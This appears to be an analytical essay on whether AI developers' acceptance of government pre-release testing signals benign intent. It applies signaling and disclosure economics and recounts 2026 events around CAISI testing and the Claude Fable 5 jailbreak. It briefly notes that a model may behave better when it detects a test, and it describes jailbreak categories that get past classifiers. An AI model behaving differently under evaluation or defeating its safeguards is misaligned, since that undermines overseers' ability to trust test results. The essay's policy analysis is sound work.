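# Accepting external testing and disclosure as a costly signal of benign AI intent

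## What accepting outside scrutiny can show about intent

A company or government that develops artificial intelligence accepts outside scrutiny when it lets people it does not control examine its work. It might give a model to a government institute for testing before release, open its records to an auditor, publish how much computing power it used, or admit inspectors from a rival state. These steps have drawbacks for the developer, since secrets leak, launches slip, and outsiders find things to criticize. Some people who study AI policy therefore treat the decision to accept scrutiny as evidence in itself, reasoning that a developer willing to accept these drawbacks probably has little to hide.

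Accepting outside scrutiny is evidence of benign intent only if an actor with something to hide would be less willing to accept it. Economists worked out much of the relevant theory between 1973 and 1981, for job applicants and for sellers of apples and diamonds, and it applies to AI laboratories with a few changes.

### Plans that outsiders cannot see

Outsiders can see an AI laboratory's products, published policies and occasional leaks, but not what its leaders plan to do. A developer that meant to misuse its systems, or to drop its precautions as soon as they became expensive, would publish much the same policies as an honest one, because publishing them is easy and admitting the truth would be ruinous. Rosenstock (2023) concludes in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* that corporate ethics statements cannot signal ethical intent on their own. A statement is informative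 only if the companies that make it behave better than the companies that don't.

Rosenstock lists agreeing to independent audits among the signals that might work better, and suggests asking how hard any such signal is to fake and how much it costs. A company can send a cheap signal without changing what it does, but it may not be able to afford an expensive one while its competitors spend nothing. Companies also can't control which of their actions other people read as signals, so a laboratory that turns an auditor away sends one even if it didn't mean to.

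In 2024 the policy researcher Miles Brundage, in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, tried to say what exactly a developer would have to demonstrate. Outsiders, on this account, should have high confidence in four things:

1. The developer will not cause a catastrophe by accident, help someone else to cause one, or guard its technology so badly that a thief could take it and cause one.
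2. What it says about testing for risks and reducing them is complete and accurate.
3. What it says about how people use its technology, and about the limits on that use, is complete and accurate.
4. It has no present plan to harm others on purpose, and if it formed one, outsiders would see signs of the change in time to act.

Brundage thought that no testing before release had come close to meeting everything on that list. Meeting it mattered because a laboratory or military that cannot tell whether its rivals are taking precautions has a motive to skip its own.

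The first item is mostly about competence, and a careless laboratory would fail it even if everyone there meant well. *Benign intent* is narrower, and here it means that an actor is not planning to harm others and intends to keep the precautions it claims to take. An actor with *hidden aims* has plans or practices that would hurt it if revealed. A company that advertises a safety test and quietly skips it has hidden aims in this sense, and so does a government with a secret weapons program.

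The idea that a price could make intentions credible had reached AI policy a year before. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions* in October 2023, a report by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. It borrowed from the study of international relations, where a costly signal is a word or deed that will cost the sender money, reputation or political standing should it go back on it. The report sorts such signals by when the sender pays:

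- Tying hands: the sender makes a public commitment, for example to test its models, and pays only if it breaks it.
- Sunk costs: the sender pays at the start, as when it builds large testing facilities.
- Installment costs: the sender goes on paying into the future, as with continuing verification of AI systems or accounting for the chips in data centers.
- Reducible costs: the sender pays at the start but can earn the money back, as with investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

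Accepting scrutiny usually combines these kinds of cost. A developer that announces it will admit testers has tied its hands, and it then bears further costs each time a new model is ready. To judge whether these costs are informative, observers need to know what the same action would have cost another developer, not just when the costs arise.

### Costly signals

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) makes this point with employers who cannot tell good workers from bad ones before hiring them. In the paper's main example, each Group I worker produces 1 unit of value and each Group II worker produces 2. Schooling makes nobody more productive, but an amount *y* of it costs a Group I worker *y* in money and effort, and a Group II worker only *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

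A Group I worker ends up with 2 − *y\** by going to school and 1 by staying away, and so stays away if *y\** is above 1. A Group II worker ends up with 2 − *y\**/2 by going to school, and so goes if *y\** is below 2. When *y\** is between 1 and 2, only Group II workers go to school, so the employer's belief that graduates are better workers is correct even though they learned nothing useful. Both groups go if *y\** is below 1, and neither goes if it is above 2.

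A *costly signal* is an action that tells observers something about its sender because it is more costly, or less worthwhile, for senders of another type. Economists say that the types *separate* when only one of them takes the action and *pool* when both do, in which case the action doesn't help observers tell them apart. Spence calls the difference in cost between types the critical assumption. If schooling cost both groups the same, both would respond to the employer's offer in the same way, and nobody could tell them apart by their diplomas. A laboratory that spends ten million dollars preparing for an audit has shown that it has the money and expects some benefit. Whether it has also shown benign intent depends on what the audit would have cost a laboratory with hidden aims.

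Spence's job market differs from AI in two ways. His employers eventually find out how productive each worker is, so they correct mistaken beliefs about graduates after a few rounds of hiring. Observers of AI developers may wait years to learn which of them had hidden aims, or never learn it. Spence also deliberately considered applicants who enter the market too rarely to care about a reputation for honesty, whereas the leading AI developers are few and repeatedly deal with the same regulators and customers. Reputation gives these developers a further reason to behave well under scrutiny, but it also gives a patient actor with hidden aims a reason to behave well for now.

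### Reading silence

A separate line of theory considers actors that decline to disclose anything. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a seller of boxes that can each hold from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows how many apples are in a box and may legally stay silent about the number, but may not lie about it. If the label is blank, a sensible buyer concludes that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have written "at least three" and charged more. By the same logic, the buyer takes "at least six" to mean exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven".

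So sellers end up disclosing everything without being forced to. The best seller discloses to stand out from the rest, the second best then has the same reason, and so on until only the worst is silent. Economists call this *unraveling*. Unlike Spence's mechanism, it works even when disclosure is free, because buyers are suspicious of any seller who holds back.

Applied to AI, the argument implies that if a developer could prove at little cost that its conduct matches its promises but declines to, observers should assume the worst. That condition may not hold, and economists have spent decades studying the ways it fails. *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) lists eight assumptions behind the basic result, including that disclosure costs nothing, that sellers fully know their own quality, and that buyers draw rational conclusions about sellers who stay silent.

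Unraveling requires evidence that observers can check. A buyer can count apples, but in Grossman's contrasting example, a patient has no practical way to verify a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, even if it is true. Benign intent is much more like the doctor's claim. A developer can prove that it ran a test, or that a model gave certain answers on a certain day, but it has no document that proves the absence of a plan. Unraveling can therefore bring out evidence about conduct, but observers must still infer intent.

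Observers must also know that the evidence exists. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) models a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but cannot misreport them. If talking is free and the buyer can tell whether the salesman has reported everything he knows, the buyer assumes the worst about any omission, so the salesman reveals everything. Milgrom then supposes that the buyer can take in only a few facts. The salesman picks the most flattering ones, and the buyer, knowing this, can infer only that the others are no better. A developer that runs hundreds of internal evaluations and publishes a dozen is in that salesman's position, except that its readers may not know how many it ran.

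The cost of disclosure must also be low, though it need not be zero. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) points out that unraveling still occurs unless the cost is big enough to cancel what some of the informed parties would gain by disclosing. Dranove and Jin report from earlier theory that when the cost is that big, only parties above a certain quality disclose. The silent group then includes middling parties as well as the worst, so an observer who assumes the worst about all of them is wrong about many.

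People do not interpret silence as the theory predicts. Jin, Luca and Martin (2015), in *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?*, had 212 students at New York University play a simplified version of the game. In each of 45 rounds, one player, the sender, saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and either reported it truthfully or said nothing. The other player then guessed the number. Senders earned more from high guesses, and guessers earned more from accurate ones. Theory predicts that senders will report everything except perhaps a 1, and that guessers will respond to silence by guessing 1. Senders reported fours and fives nearly always and threes 89% of the time, but twos only 41% of the time. When senders stayed silent, the secret number averaged 1.58, while the guesses averaged 2.02. Because guesses were too high, it was reasonable for a sender with a 2 to stay silent.

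When Jin and colleagues showed players how often senders had reported each number, their guesses improved and senders disclosed more. The main experiment gave players no feedback between rounds, which makes it a fair stand-in for AI, where the public seldom learns what a silent company withheld. In a separate run with full feedback, play moved toward complete unraveling.

### What openness costs, and whom

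Developers and governments most readily object that outside scrutiny can leak secrets. Brundage concedes that the information needed to demonstrate benignness may compromise intellectual property, security or users' privacy, and regards this as the basic difficulty in both arms control and AI. Even careful redaction does not prevent all leakage. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) starts from Anthropic's April 2026 disclosure that an unreleased model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found serious vulnerabilities in widely used software. The news helped defenders prepare, but every competitor also learned from it that Anthropic had built a model capable of this.

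Ding models a laboratory that has verified evidence of a hazard and must decide whether to publish it, while a rival watches and decides whether to speed up its own research. A laboratory far along in its work has a more valuable lead, loses more when the rival speeds up, and so withholds its findings more often. By this reasoning, losses from leaks vary a good deal between developers depending on how much there is to steal, and good intentions do not reduce them.

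Delays, demands on staff time and criticism also affect everyone. Outside testing takes weeks that a company would rather spend selling. Engineers have to prepare access, answer questions and remove sensitive details; Ding includes independent validation and redaction in the cost of a report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the presentation of Anthropic's warning "fear-based marketing," and a developer whose testers publish an unflattering result can expect harsher criticism. Disclosure can also cause problems later. Dranove and Jin cite work on sellers who keep quiet about a good result because they fear having to explain their silence when a later result is bad.

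These items make up the *common cost*, the part of the cost of openness that both types bear. Outsiders can easily misjudge its size. CSET cautions that companies may view a signal's costs differently from governments, or from companies in other countries, so an official may regard an expense as a sacrifice when the company counts it as advertising.

Disclosure creates some legal risk for honest and dishonest companies alike. An honest company's internal documents will contain careless emails and half-finished risk assessments that a plaintiff's lawyer can use, but a company that has lied to regulators risks far more from the same search of its files. The only burdens that fall entirely on an actor with hidden aims are the risk that inspectors will discover those aims and the effort of concealing them.

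### A worked example

Suppose outsiders trust an actor that accepts inspection, and this trust is worth 10 units to it through benefits such as sales, lighter regulation or a rival standing down. Every actor that accepts inspection loses 4, whether or not it has hidden aims. If inspectors discover hidden aims, the actor loses another 20, which covers both punishment and forfeited trust. Refusing inspection is worth 0.

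A benign actor has nothing to discover. It gains 10, pays 4, and accepts.

Whether an actor with hidden aims accepts an inspection depends on the *detection probability*, *p*, which is the chance that the inspection finds hidden aims if they exist. The actor's expected loss from accepting is 4 + 20*p*, so it accepts if this is less than the benefit of 10, which means *p* is below 0.3. If *p* is 0.2, for example, the expected loss is only 8. The actor then accepts the inspection just as a benign actor would, so acceptance shows nothing about intent.

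If inspectors demand more time, more paperwork and more public embarrassment, the common cost rises equally for both types. At *p* = 0.1, an actor with hidden aims refuses scrutiny once the common cost passes 8, because it expects to lose another 2 from discovery. A benign actor refuses once the cost passes 10. Acceptance therefore separates them only between 8 and 10, where a benign actor keeps so little of the benefit that slightly misjudging its costs can make it refuse too. The table gives this range for other values of *p*.

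| Detection probability *p* | Expected price for an actor with hidden aims (common cost 4) | Its choice | Common costs at which only benign actors accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | accepts | none |
| 0.1 | 6 | accepts | 8 to 10 |
| 0.2 | 8 | accepts | 6 to 10 |
| 0.3 | 10 | indifferent | 4 to 10 |
| 0.5 | 14 | refuses | 0 to 10 |

In Spence's model, schooling also separates the two groups only when the requirement falls within a certain range, but each extra year costs the weaker group twice as much, so a higher requirement widens the gap between the groups' costs. Raising the common cost of an inspection leaves the gap at 20*p*. At *p* = 0.5, even an inspection with no common cost would separate the types. Anyone who wants acceptance to be informative should therefore raise the detection probability or the penalty, and keep the burden on honest actors as low as possible.

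Detection probability, *p*, depends most on *scope*, meaning which models, sites, records, people and dates the inspected party opens to inspectors. In a *partial inspection*, the scope leaves out places where hidden aims could lie, so *p* can be close to zero even if the inspectors are diligent. Brundage mentions a laboratory that deceptively chooses which model its auditors see. An actor that sets the scope is in effect choosing its own *p*. It also bases its decision on its private estimate of *p*, which may be much lower than the public imagines. Governments with secret weapons programs have admitted inspectors because they privately judged detection unlikely.

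The example also sets the value of trust at 10 for everybody, but an actor with hidden aims might value trust more, because trust gives it time to carry them out. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) see this as a central obstacle for a United States that wanted to reassure other countries about its use of very powerful AI. If such AI promised overwhelming power, an aggressive government might be willing to fake restraint for years until it held that power. If trust is worth 16 to the actor with hidden aims, that actor accepts any inspection with *p* below 0.6, twice the earlier threshold. Outside rewards for openness, such as contracts reserved for companies that admit auditors, also make that actor more willing to accept inspection, since they raise the value of acceptance for both types. Ding finds something similar for safety warnings. If a laboratory gains nothing from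 a warning except a lower risk of accident, giving the warning shows that the laboratory expects it to reduce that risk. A subsidy for warnings weakens this inference.

Patell and Guest add that signaling models treat an actor's type as fixed, though governments change hands and people change their minds. Choosing different numbers for the model doesn't remove this problem. Accepting scrutiny can therefore show only the intent of the actor that accepted, at the time it did so.

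### When circumstances differ

When all actors of the same type face the same costs and benefits, they make the same choice. Real actors differ in their costs, in how much they need trust and in how well they can conceal things. Some benign developers will refuse, for example because their lead is so valuable that leaks alone would cost them more than 10. Some actors with hidden aims will refuse because they have left too many traces. Acceptance therefore shifts an observer's belief without settling it, and the size of the shift depends on how often each type accepts.

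Suppose 90% of benign actors and 60% of actors with hidden aims accept outside scrutiny, and an observer initially gives each actor a 0.6 probability of being benign. Among 100 such actors, 60 would be benign, and 54 of those would accept. Of the 40 with hidden aims, 24 would accept. Since 54 of the 78 actors that accept are benign, seeing an actor accept should raise the observer's probability to 0.69. Only 6 of the 22 that refuse are benign, so a refusal should lower it to 0.27.

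Refusal changes the estimate much more than acceptance does, because most actors of both types accept. Still, more than a quarter of those that refuse in this example are benign, so assuming the worst would wrong them, though it would be right if disclosure were easy.

If the inspection is more thorough, so that only 10% of actors with hidden aims accept, the accepting group is 54 benign actors and 4 others. Acceptance then raises the probability that an actor is benign to 0.93, and refusal lowers it to 0.14. Benign actors accept at the same rate as before and give up just as much by doing so, but their acceptance is now much stronger evidence of benign intent because fewer actors with hidden aims are willing to imitate it.

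The percentages are invented, and nobody has a long record of AI developers known to be honest or dishonest from which to estimate real ones. An observer who judges a developer by its openness is guessing how many bad actors would have been just as open, and it is better to make that guess explicit.

### The decision and the findings

The discussion so far concerns only the decision to let inspectors in. Their findings are a second piece of evidence, which can be strong when the decision itself is weak evidence, or the reverse.

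In the first case, 78 actors accepted inspection, 24 of them with hidden aims. If those 24 accepted because they correctly put the chance of discovery at 0.2, inspectors catch about 5 of them, and a clean report raises the probability that an actor is benign only from 0.69 to 0.74. The low chance of discovery that made inspection safe to accept also makes a clean report weak evidence. Findings are most informative when inspectors turn out to be better than the inspected party expected. If the 24 had been badly mistaken and the true chance had been 0.8, inspectors would have caught about 19, and a clean report would have raised the probability to 0.92.

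When everyone knows an inspection is thorough, observers learn most of what they can about intent from whether an actor accepts it. Actors with hidden aims decline, so nearly all who accept are benign, and their clean reports add little new information. If a law compels every developer to submit, compliance shows little about intent, but the findings keep whatever value they had.

An audit's findings also depend on who conducts it. Dranove and Jin describe how bond issuers choose and pay the agencies that rate their bonds, which may tempt the agencies to be generous in the hope of further business. An AI developer that chooses and pays its own auditor creates the same temptation. In terms of the example, this lowers *p*, so both the developer's acceptance of the audit and a clean report are weaker evidence of benign intent.

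Test findings and a developer's decision to accept testing help answer different questions. Testers who establish that a model will not help a user build a biological weapon have learned something about the first item on Brundage's list, accidents and misuse. If their results match what the company had published, they have learned something about the second. They have learned very little about the fourth, whether the people in charge plan to do harm, because a developer can put a well-behaved model to bad use or train another one later. The developer's willingness to be examined may be better evidence on that question, provided that a developer with such plans would have had reason to fear the examination.

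## Letting government institutes test models before release

*Pre-deployment testing*, in which outsiders test a model before its release, became a formal arrangement between the US government and AI companies in August 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed a memorandum with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the institute would receive major new models from both companies before and after public release, and would work with them on research into measuring and reducing risks. It also planned to suggest safety improvements together with its British counterpart, which was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and is now called the AI Security Institute (AISI).

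The memoranda were not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, so either company could walk away. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic Agree to Work With US Institute on Safety* (2024) placed the news amid a growing push to regulate catastrophic AI risks, including a controversial bill in California. Both companies therefore had a reason to sign that had little to do with their intentions, since showing that voluntary tests work could help a company avoid compulsory ones.

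### From two developers to five

The Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. It also renegotiated the OpenAI and Anthropic agreements to fit its priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI, which brought the number of large US developers taking part to five.

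The 2024 announcement was mostly about safety research, whereas NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* is mostly about national security. One of its stated aims is for the government to understand AI capabilities and the state of international competition. A developer that joined in 2026 was agreeing to help the government track a strategic technology as well as to have its precautions checked.

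The 2026 announcement is also more specific about what testers get:

- Models that the public has not seen, and in some cases may not see for a long time.
- Versions with safeguards reduced or removed, which developers provide "frequently".
- Testing in classified settings.
- Further assessment after release.

Removing the safeguards matters because an ordinary commercial model refuses many dangerous requests. Testing only that version shows how well it refuses, but not what a thief or a clever user could get out of it if the refusals failed. Testing in classified settings lets officials use what they know about real threats without revealing it to the company. Specialists from other agencies can take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, which CAISI convenes, and they regularly give feedback.

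By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that had not yet been released. That total also includes evaluations of models already on sale, and NIST does not break it down by company. Still, the total suggests that the agreements led to regular work.

Both announcements cover access to models, and neither mentions access to a company's internal records, plans or staff messages. Testers can discover that a model is more dangerous than its maker admits, or that its safeguards are weaker than advertised. But testing a finished model reveals little about how the company trained it, and a model may behave better than usual when it detects signs of a test.

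The public may not learn the results of government testing. In June 2026 the Trump administration reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). Without those reports, outsiders can see that a developer accepted testing but not how the testing went, unless the developer tells them.

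### Executive Order 14409

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It sets up a second route for government testing, alongside the CAISI agreements, and applies only to models with advanced hacking abilities. The procedure in Section 3 runs as follows:

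1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), working with other offices, develop a classified benchmark for these abilities. They also set the threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is still building crosses the threshold.
3. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the director of CISA and others.
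4. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

Under the order's wording, the 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be well before the public release. They are often described instead as a period before public release, as in ABC News' *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026). The government also has to protect the developer's intellectual property and guard against leaks by insiders. The order explicitly creates no power to require a license or advance clearance for a new model.

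Lawyers who advised AI companies on the order noted that much of it would stay out of public view. The law firm Ropes & Gray pointed out in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that an intelligence agency makes the final decision, rather than a civilian body such as NIST. Another firm, Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), warned that classification may let the government widen or narrow its review without telling anyone.

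Because the threshold and the tests are secret, only the government and perhaps the developer can estimate the detection probability. The NSA may therefore learn something about a company from its decision to join, while the company's customers and foreign rivals may learn very little.

Officials finished the voluntary AI testing framework on time. Rozen (2026), in *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*, reported its completion on August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI systems had broken into other companies' computers. The official who announced it did not immediately explain what the government would measure or how it would report results. Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, added that the White House had not announced when companies would start using it. The framework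 was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

A month later, the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organization in Washington, published a more pointed criticism. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch mistakes. It proposes that government-funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on developers for money, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The paper also recommends that NIST publish criteria for trusted partners, since the order contains none.

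As a check on the director, the order requires consultation with other officials. That might catch a technical error, but those officials all work for the same president, and their advice is presumably as secret as the benchmark. An independent assessor would help outsiders even if the benchmark stayed classified, because they would no longer have to trust a single agency. This would take some extra time, which the federation accepts.

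### How testers examined Fable 5

Anthropic has described the testing of one model, Claude Fable 5, in some detail. It released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a successor to April's Mythos Preview, on June 9, 2026, a week after Trump signed the order. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 has strong safeguards and went on sale to the public, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that use it to find and fix flaws in their own software, under a program called Project Glasswing.

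In the weeks before the launch, the US government, AISI, several private organizations and Anthropic's own teams tried to defeat Fable's safeguards by finding *jailbreaks*, which are ways of phrasing requests that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that this testing took thousands of hours in total, but does not break the hours down by group.

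Much of Fable's protection comes from classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests or answers that look like help with hacking. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company set them to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak only gets past the blocks on requests within that margin. A narrow harmful jailbreak unlocks a specific dangerous behavior, and a universal one unlocks a whole class of them. None of the testers had found a universal jailbreak by the launch.

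Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, found a way past the safeguards within about two days of the release. Their method got Fable to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. It classed the jailbreak as minor. Katie Moussouris, a security executive Anthropic had shared Amazon's report with, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. Administration officials, however, thought the finding was serious.

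Anthropic trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupts more ordinary programming work. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, in Anthropic's words, agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official said CAISI and the NSA told Anthropic that its first changes weren't good enough and that it had to make more. Both accounts could be true, since CAISI may have admired the safeguards as a whole and still wanted this gap closed. But the public learned of CAISI's favorable verdict from Anthropic, which benefited from it.

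The earlier tests also show that a clean result rules out little. Two governments and several private groups had tested Fable for weeks, and another company then found something new almost at once. The earlier testers may have missed it, or they may have seen similar behavior and thought it harmless, since the absence of a universal jailbreak does not rule out minor ones. Either way, the finding concerned the quality of the safeguards and was not evidence that Anthropic had been hiding something.

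### Whether testing led to the export ban

Three days after the launch, the government forced both models off the market. The evidence suggests that it was not acting on anything its own testers had found with Anthropic's permission, so the episode probably doesn't show that a developer can lose a great deal by granting access.

*The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of how it started. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings to White House officials during a call about another subject. They suggested that he tell the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. At least five other companies also contacted the administration, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

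Early in the afternoon of June 12, the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take the models down. That evening, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required government approval before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 was available to the public again on July 1.

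The finding that set off the ban came from a private company testing a model already on sale. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company had informed the government about the planned release several times and that the government had not objected. A US official said that the government ran its own tests of the jailbreak only after it became clear that someone needed to deal with the problem. No account attributes the ban to the tests Anthropic had agreed to before launch.

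The export controls had other causes besides Amazon's report. The Pentagon had already labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, although one White House official described that dispute as unrelated. Officials also disliked how Anthropic had responded to the jailbreak. One blamed the company's "recklessness", according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026). In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), a source familiar with the administration's thinking claimed that Anthropic had at first refused to do anything, but a source close to the company denied this.

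Another cause involved openness about who would receive the model. Some weeks earlier, Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organizations that would receive Mythos, and the administration approved it. The company later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that the administration suspected of having ties to China, and Anthropic cut off a global telecommunications company at the government's request. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the longer list damaged trust and that the NSA was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable's launch.

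A company that had never shared its customer list would have given officials less to object to, at least for a while. This disadvantage of disclosure could discourage other developers from volunteering similar information. But officials resented the expansion, not being told about it, and they might have reacted worse had they discovered it themselves. This episode is only weak evidence that transparency made Anthropic worse off overall.

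The ban also did not show other developers that refusing government tests would protect them. Amazon did not need government access to find the jailbreak, and could have done the same with a model that no official had ever seen. If anything, these events would make a developer want government testers to find such a problem before launch, when fixing it might delay the release by days rather than leave the developer without a product for almost three weeks.

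### The price of taking part

Delay is the easiest burden to measure. The law firm Skadden, in *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for up to 30 days of government access. Losing a month is serious for a company whose competitors release a new model every few months, although government testing can overlap with tests the company would run anyway. Axios reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was on hold in early July while the company held daily technical discussions with the government about releasing it. That hold followed the ban, so it isn't a good guide to how long an ordinary test would delay a release.

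Testing also takes up staff and computing power. When the government lifted the controls, Anthropic promised to assign technical staff to work alongside government evaluators, form joint research teams and provide significant computing power. It also promised to give officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. Anthropic presented these steps partly as continuing nearly two years of joint testing, which suggests that it had found the earlier work tolerable. The new promises are harder to interpret as a free choice, because Anthropic made them just as it was settling a dispute with the government, which would benefit from them.

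Leaks are potentially the most damaging consequence of government testing. A version of a leading model without safeguards is valuable to both competitors and criminals, and specialists from several agencies may work with it. The government evidently takes this risk seriously. The executive order requires protections for confidentiality and intellectual property, and in March 2026 CAISI began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems without exposing confidential data, as Edwards (2026) reported in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*. None of the announcements reports a leak, but a government agency would have little reason to publicize one.

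Almost all of this burden falls equally on honest and dishonest developers, so a developer's willingness to accept it is little evidence of benign intent. The government could also penalize a developer for what the tests reveal, and that threat has been credible since June 2026. A developer that had lied about its safeguards would have more to fear from such a penalty than an honest one, but honest developers also have a good deal to fear. Anthropic suspects that no company can currently make a model that resists every jailbreak, and warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases. If regulators punish ordinary imperfection as harshly as deceit, the penalty also falls equally on honest and dishonest developers.

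### Why any developer might join

Developers get free expert help from the tests. NIST lists voluntary product improvements among the purposes of the agreements, and government specialists may know about threats that a company's staff have never encountered. A company planning to misuse its models would still want to prevent theft and embarrassing accidents, so it would welcome this help too.

Government testing is also good publicity. On the evening of the ban, Anthropic defended Fable by pointing out that the US government and AISI had helped test it. Any developer can use that argument, because listeners rarely ask how long each tester had or what the tester was allowed to examine.

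Government contracts are a less certain benefit. CAISI has partnered with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, on ways to evaluate AI systems. A developer that knows CAISI's methods might have an easier time selling to the government, but the announcements don't make pre-deployment testing a condition of sale. Testing also doesn't guarantee the government's favor. Anthropic was one of the first two companies to agree to it, and the administration later ordered federal agencies to stop using its models.

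Developers that take part can also influence the rules. Rozen reported that the White House invited Anthropic to a meeting about the new tests in August, and that OpenAI and Google were said to have been invited too. Rozen also reported that Sam Altman had visited the previous week to discuss the tests and OpenAI's upcoming models. Anthropic has offered to contribute evaluations that the government could apply to the whole industry. This may well produce better tests, since companies understand their models better than anyone, but it also lets a developer steer testers toward problems it has already solved.

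The ban gave developers a stronger incentive to volunteer, because they wanted to avoid a ban of their own. "This is a de-facto licensing regime," one person told Axios, predicting that companies would not dare to defy the White House. An administration official said that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the administration. That is hard to reconcile with the executive order, which disclaims any mandatory clearance, but developers deciding whether to volunteer have to consider what officials might do as well as what the order permits. Even before the ban, lawyers at Taft had suggested in *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* (2026) that participation might become an industry norm.

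In the worked example, refusing inspection carried no penalty, and an actor with hidden aims accepted if the detection probability was below 0.3. If refusing instead carries a penalty of 6, because officials distrust the company and may delay its products, the same actor accepts at any probability below 0.6. Pressure to volunteer therefore gets more models tested but makes volunteering less informative about intent.

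### What joining showed in 2024 and shows now

When only OpenAI and Anthropic had signed testing agreements, an observer could at least compare them with companies that hadn't. The two had accepted an untested arrangement with a new institute, without knowing how well their secrets would be protected or whether competitors would follow. This was modest evidence that they didn't expect testers to find anything ruinous. It wasn't stronger because the agreements weren't binding and covered only models, and because the threat of regulation gave both companies a reason to look cooperative.

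The absence of Google, Microsoft and xAI from the 2024 announcement was even weaker evidence, because they may have been negotiating or waiting to see how the first agreements worked, rather than refusing. All three signed later, after the government had changed its priorities. This could mean that they had never had anything to fear from testing, or that the reasons to join had grown.

To illustrate the change with invented numbers, suppose again that a given developer has a 0.6 probability of being benign. Suppose also that in 2024, 50% of benign developers and 30% of those with hidden aims would have joined. Joining then raises the probability to 0.71, and staying out lowers it to 0.52. Now suppose that by late 2026 the shares are 98% and 95%, because joining is normal and refusing is risky. Joining then raises the probability only to 0.61, while refusing lowers it to 0.38.

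A developer's willingness to be tested is better evidence that it has strong safeguards than that it has no plan to do harm later. A developer that falsely claimed to have strong safeguards could expect government testers to notice, so agreeing to tests is some evidence that the claim is true, provided that the testers see the version it will release. Tests of today's model are unlikely to expose a plan to do harm later, so joining would have shown almost nothing about such plans even when only two companies had joined.

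Now that all five developers take part, observers can learn more from how each one does so than from participation itself. A developer might hand over a model early enough for testers to finish, let CAISI publish an unflattering result, or voluntarily postpone a launch because of a finding. Each of these would be less attractive to a developer that wanted only the reputation for being tested. Refusal has also become more informative. Observers can learn more when a developer withholds a model from an institute that expected to test it than when it hands one over. Such withholding was the issue in the September 2026 dispute over British access.

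## The models withheld from Britain's AI Security Institute in September 2026

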